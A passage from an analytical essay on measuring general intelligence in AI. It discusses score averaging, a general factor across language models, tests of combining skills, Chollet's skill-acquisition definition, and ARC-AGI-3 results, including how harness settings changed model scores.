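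The stricter the average, the more the result depends on how finely we divide the abilities. GPT-5 earned six of the ten points for hearing, all for transcribing and producing speech and none for rhythm or judging music. Fourati calculates that a geometric mean of these narrower scores would put its hearing close to zero. Yet many people with no sense of rhythm hear well. A blind person would score zero for visual processing, and so zero overall on a strict geometric mean, though blind people clearly have general intelligence. Counting only the essential abilities could avoid this problem, but neither paper has a test for which abilities are essential.

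Whether one ability can make up for another depends on the task. A courier can find a desk by reading the sign or by asking, so being good at one is enough. But if a task needs ten abilities at once, even the geometric mean may overstate how well a system will do. A system with ten scores of 90 per cent has a mean of 90 per cent, however it is calculated. If each score is the system's chance of getting that part right, and its mistakes are independent, it will complete the task only 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 35 per cent of the time.

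All these averages are calculated from separate scores, so ten unconnected programs, each perfect at one ability, could do very well on any of them. The programs would fail tests that combine abilities, such as answering questions about a film, which requires seeing, hearing and working memory. Hendrycks and colleagues include several such tests, which are more relevant to integration than the method of averaging is.

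### A general factor in language models

If something connects a model's abilities, models that are good at one thing might tend to be good at others. In *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, Krakauer (2026) looked for this pattern by treating 39 models like people taking 14 tests. Only 19 models had scores on all five of his main tests, which covered general knowledge, school mathematics, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science. A single factor accounted for 90 per cent of the differences between those 19 models' scores, far more than *g* usually explains in people or animals.

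Part of the reason is that newer models are better at nearly everything. When Krakauer removed the steady improvement over time, the share fell to 77 per cent. He also compared models released close together. The factor explained 92 per cent among seven models from March 2023 to March 2024, and 77 per cent among seven from the following six months. He attributes the fall to specialization. In the earlier period, all the companies were building larger models of much the same type. They then began to try different designs and to train models specifically for reasoning or programming. With only seven models in each period, though, one or two unusual ones could account for much of the change. The newest models he studied show signs of a second factor, but his statistical test does not confirm it.

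After Krakauer subtracted the general factor, most of the remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24, and he infers that models gain one capability at the expense of another. But the subtraction would make the average negative even without such a trade-off. Since the five tests contribute almost equally to the factor, removing it amounts to comparing each of a model's scores with that model's own average, and scores above an average have to be balanced by scores below it. If the remainders vary by equal amounts, the correlations must average −1 ÷ (5 − 1) = −0.25. Competition mathematics still correlated positively with graduate science, and school mathematics with programming, which is more informative than the negative average.

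Finding even a strong factor would not reveal what produces it. *Unsocial Intelligence* (Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart, 2024) points out that critics have made this complaint about *g* in psychology for decades. Factor analysis shows that a common cause could explain the correlations, but many other causal structures could explain them equally well. For language models, known candidates include similar designs, overlapping training data, and the amount of computation used in training. The paper also describes a circularity. If intelligence is whatever the tests measure, good results on the tests can't be independent evidence of intelligence.

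They mention that the factor could be kept in a more modest role, as shorthand for the correlations. On this reading, Krakauer's results help predict one score from another but are irrelevant to whether any model has general intelligence. A decline in the factor would not mean that models had become less general either, because the factor, like *g*, describes differences within a group, not the range of any one member's abilities.

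### Combining skills in ways nobody trained

Researchers can test whether a system can combine its skills by giving it combinations it has not seen before. An early test of this kind for language models was *Skill-Mix* (2023), by Dingli Yu, Simran Kaur and colleagues. They listed about a hundred language skills, such as using a metaphor or showing a self-serving bias, and a hundred topics. They then picked several skills and a topic at random and asked a model to write a few sentences on the topic that showed all the skills. There are 79,208,745 ways to choose five skills from 101, and nearly eight billion combinations with the topic included. The training text is unlikely to have contained examples of most of them.

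GPT-4 did reasonably well at combining five skills, while weaker models had trouble with fewer. The researchers concluded that GPT-4 was not merely repeating combinations it had seen. One weakness is that other language models graded most of the answers. The experiment shows that a model can combine skills in ways it did not see in training, but not that a system can get from basic abilities to language, because all the skills tested already involved language.

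Failures are harder to interpret, because a system may fail at a combined task only because it is unreliable at the parts. In 2024, Arian Hosseini and colleagues addressed this by chaining two school mathematics problems, so that the answer to the first supplied a number in the second. If a model solves 90 per cent of each kind of problem separately, it should solve about 0.9 × 0.9 = 81 per cent of the pairs. If it solves only 60 per cent, the 21-point shortfall is attributed to a failure to combine the two steps. Many models had such a gap, especially small ones and those specialized in mathematics. One specialized model solved over 80 per cent of a set of competition problems but fewer than 60 per cent of the chained school problems.

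Eponon, Batyrshin and colleagues (2026), in *How Psychological Learning Paradigms Shaped and Constrained Artificial Intelligence*, cite this experiment as evidence that such models "cannot" chain two elementary operations. That is too strong, since a model that solves more than half the pairs can evidently chain them sometimes. They argue that the architecture is at fault and that scale won't fix it. They rely on the philosopher Kenneth Aizawa, who imagined a machine that builds sentences out of words like "John", "Mary" and "loves", but whose program lets it write "John loves Mary" and not "Mary loves John". So a system may be able to build wholes out of parts without being able to rearrange the parts.

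Aizawa's point is that we need to look beyond a system's basic design to explain why it can rearrange its parts. This doesn't mean that a system can't rearrange them or learn to. In 2018, Brenden Lake and Marco Baroni found that neural networks that had learned "jump" and "walk twice" mostly failed at "jump twice". In 2023, they trained another network on a long series of small artificial languages, each with its own words and rules. When they gave it a few examples of a new language, it combined the unfamiliar words about as accurately as people did. The network had learned from its training to recombine words, though nothing in its design required this.

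A 2025 experiment more cleanly separated having skills from combining them. In *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, Lifan Yuan, Weize Chen and colleagues taught a language model functions that transform strings of letters. The functions had meaningless names, so the model could not guess what they did. Suppose one function reverses a string and another doubles its last letter. Applied to "abc" in that order, they give "cba" and then "cbaa". In the opposite order, they give "abcc" and then "ccba".

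Once the model knew the individual functions, the researchers stopped showing it the definitions and trained it by reinforcement learning, rewarding it when its final answer was correct. Some versions practised only single functions, and others practised applying two in a row. Practice on single functions did little to help with longer chains of functions. Practice on pairs helped with new pairs and with chains of three or more, although accuracy fell as the chains grew. As a control, the researchers trained the model to imitate worked answers to the same paired problems, but this didn't produce the same improvement.

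The skill of combining also carried over to an arithmetic puzzle, a different kind of task, provided that the model already knew the individual operations. The model had every function it needed but still had to learn how to chain them, which is evidence against the idea that a collection of abilities is enough. But a simple reward was enough for it to learn chaining, and what it learned was not tied to particular functions, so a hard parochialist could reasonably count chaining as one more basic ability. Still, the experiment did not start from basic abilities alone, because the model had learned from a great deal of human writing before it was taught any of the functions.

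### Chollet's distinction and ARC-AGI-3

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the AI researcher François Chollet argued that testing skill is the wrong way to measure intelligence, because developers can give a system almost any skill by supplying enough training data or building in enough knowledge. He defined intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking into account what it already knew and how much experience it needed. If two delivery robots find their way around an office equally well, but one needed 10,000 practice runs and the other needed ten, the second is much better at acquiring the skill.

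Chollet designed a series of puzzles called ARC to measure this, and later co-founded the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs them. The third version, ARC-AGI-3, came out in March 2026 and consists of small interactive games. Players get no instructions and have to find out by experiment what each action does and what counts as winning. According to The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*, people with no prior knowledge solved all 135 games.

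The score for each level depends on how many actions the model needs compared with the second-best of ten people playing for the first time. ARC Prize divides the person's number of actions by the model's and squares the result. If the person needed 10 actions and the model needed 20, the model gets (10 ÷ 20)² = 25 per cent. If the model needed 100, it gets 1 per cent. It gets no bonus for using fewer actions than the person.

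| Date (2026) | Model | Set-up | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | Standard | 0.50% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | Standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | Standard | 30.2% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI's own, with two extra settings | 38.3% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | Provider Adapter | 99.9% |

The figure for March is from ARC Prize's technical report, as revised in April. The first reports put the best score even lower, at 0.37 per cent. Eponon and colleagues could still point to scores like these when they wrote, also in March, of the "persistent difficulty" that neural models have with ARC tasks. ARC-AGI-3 can no longer be used as an example of something AI systems cannot do, since ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human on 96 per cent of levels.

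In some of the early failures, models did not combine what they had learned. ARC Prize examined 160 attempts by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, both of which scored under 1 per cent. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the models often identified what individual actions did without working out how the game as a whole worked. In one game, Opus 4.7 found by its fourth step that one action rotated a container, and by its sixth that another poured paint. It never worked out that it had to line up the container and then pour to copy the picture in the corner. The models also mistook unfamiliar games for old ones such as Tetris or Breakout, and wasted actions following the wrong rules. Astra, by contrast, wrote down the rules of each game in a symbolic shorthand that it invented.

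The rise from 0.50 to 62.7 per cent in six months overstates how abruptly the models improved, because the scoring squares the ratio of human actions to model actions. A model that gradually went from needing five times as many actions as the human to needing a quarter more would go from 4 to 64 per cent. ARC-AGI-3 is also limited on Chollet's own terms, because it counts the experience a model uses inside a game but not the experience it had in training. A person and a model that each solve a level in 20 actions get the same score, even though the model trained on vastly more material than the person met in a lifetime of ordinary play. If efficiency includes everything a system learned from, we can't yet say that Astra acquires skills as efficiently as people do.

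### Thirty-seven points from the software around the model

Astra's two scores came from the same model run with different harnesses, the software that passes the game to the model and carries out its moves. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* says the Standard harness lets the model carry forward notes it chooses to keep. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's earlier reasoning from one move to the next, and summarizes long histories instead of cutting them off.

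OpenAI had already tried the same two features with GPT-5.6 Sol, as it describes in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). In one game, no leading model had got past the first level in the official set-up, but Sol finished all six levels with the new settings. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* explains that the official set-up had been discarding Sol's reasoning after every action.

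Keeping its reasoning improved Astra's score more than raising its reasoning effort did. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in the Provider Adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than in the Standard harness with its reasoning effort at maximum. Where it succeeded in both harnesses, Astra also used about half as many tokens in the adapter.

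This is good evidence that integration matters, at least if connecting a system's present thinking to its past thinking counts as integration, because the model had the same knowledge and skills in both tests. But if the model has learned to rely on its earlier reasoning, removing that reasoning may handicap it. The 37-point difference would then reflect what the Standard harness takes away at least as much as what the adapter adds.

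Some of a system's apparent generality may also come from the people who write its harness. When researchers at Duke University helped test a harness built by hand for one game, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on that game and 0 per cent on an unfamiliar one. The harness contained its designers' understanding of the first game, which did not help in the second. Chollet rejects harnesses that are designed for the benchmark or contain knowledge of its format, but accepts general settings that any customer can use, as long as the developer reports them.

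The Provider Adapter seems to fall on the right side of that line, because keeping one's reasoning and summarizing it are useful in nearly any task. They also look like forms of memory, which many animals have. A hard parochialist can therefore take some encouragement from Astra's second score, because a simple, general kind of connection made an enormous difference. A critic can answer that Astra itself wrote the reasoning worth keeping. With the same adapter, the delivery robot's navigation program would have only routes and sensor readings to summarize.

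### All-or-nothing generality or breadth across tasks

The forum post *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* holds that a system either has general intelligence or lacks it, with nothing in between. The post compares this to computational universality, which is also all-or-nothing and takes surprisingly little to achieve. On this view, the crucial component can build new ways of thinking for an unfamiliar situation instead of choosing from those it already has.

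The post uses a simple addition problem to explain what language models lacked at the time. A model told that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asked for 3 plus vulpnftj answers 2, although it has presumably never seen a variable with that name. The author suggests that the model inserts the new name and value into an arithmetic procedure it learned in training. Larger procedures work the same way, so the model can handle an enormous variety of questions while adapting only "in known ways". The author concludes that scaling up such models will not produce general intelligence.

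In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) argue that researchers should stop looking for a hidden component. They define generality as expected performance across a range of tasks, which they say we can pursue without assuming that a single thing called intelligence explains it. In their example, three engineers build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. The first trains her robot for all three sports. The second trains hers only for handball and badminton, and it fails at polo. The third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" and finds that no one quantity can serve all three sports. Dhar and colleagues stipulate this last result rather than demonstrate it, so the example shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a hidden component, but it doesn't show that no such component exists.

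They also want evaluators to look at how success declines as tasks become harder. A system that succeeds at most tasks up to some level of difficulty and fails at most tasks beyond it counts as more general than one whose successes are scattered across levels. By itself, this measure favours weak systems. A system that can do only the very easiest tasks has its successes packed closely together, so it scores higher for generality than one that can do everything up to a much harder level. We therefore also need to know how difficult the tasks a system can do are.

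If generality is breadth, it should grow piecemeal. A system's results on a fair sample of tasks should roughly predict its results on others of the same sort, but nothing would guarantee success on a different sort. If generality is all-or-nothing, a system without it should do well on familiar kinds of problem and fail badly on truly new ones, while a system with it should handle new kinds until it runs out of memory or time. Once a system gains generality, its abilities should rise very quickly, because the same component would serve every subject.

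The jump on ARC-AGI-3 may not be the threshold the post describes, because there were intermediate scores of 7.8 and 30.2 per cent, and changing the harness moved Astra's score by more than a third of the scale. It would be strange if preserving a model's notes to itself turned a system without general intelligence into one with it. The results fit the gradual view somewhat better, but they do not refute the post's theory, under which a general component might at first be too weak to change the system's behaviour much. That makes the theory hard to test from outside, as its author admits. Researchers who can examine a model's internal workings would have to find the component, if it exists.

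Someone can also believe in a sharp threshold without siding with Negarestani. The post rejects the premise that general intelligence is only more of what animals have, but predicts that an ordinary learning algorithm will assemble the missing component if it trains under the right conditions. If that component were made of simple parts in an unusual arrangement, basic abilities might still be enough.

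### What a perfect score would leave open

Astra gets a nearly perfect score in the Provider Adapter, but such a score can't settle whether basic abilities are enough for general intelligence. The games contain no text and no one to talk to, so a creature without language could in principle play them. Astra, however, had learned from human language and played by writing rules in an invented notation, so its success doesn't show whether a system without language could have done as well.

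An experiment closer to the hard parochialist's claim would start with separate programs for seeing, remembering, predicting and exploring, none of which had learned from human writing. The researchers would announce in advance how they planned to connect the programs, then test the combined system on unfamiliar games. A good score would be evidence that combining basic abilities can produce flexible problem-solving, while a bad score would be evidence only against that set of abilities connected in that way.

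A machine that passed ARC-AGI-3 might still lack general intelligence in Negarestani's sense. If judging means answering to other speakers, we would also need to know how the machine responds when another agent tells it that it is wrong and explains why. The test cannot show this, because nobody in its games disagrees with the player.
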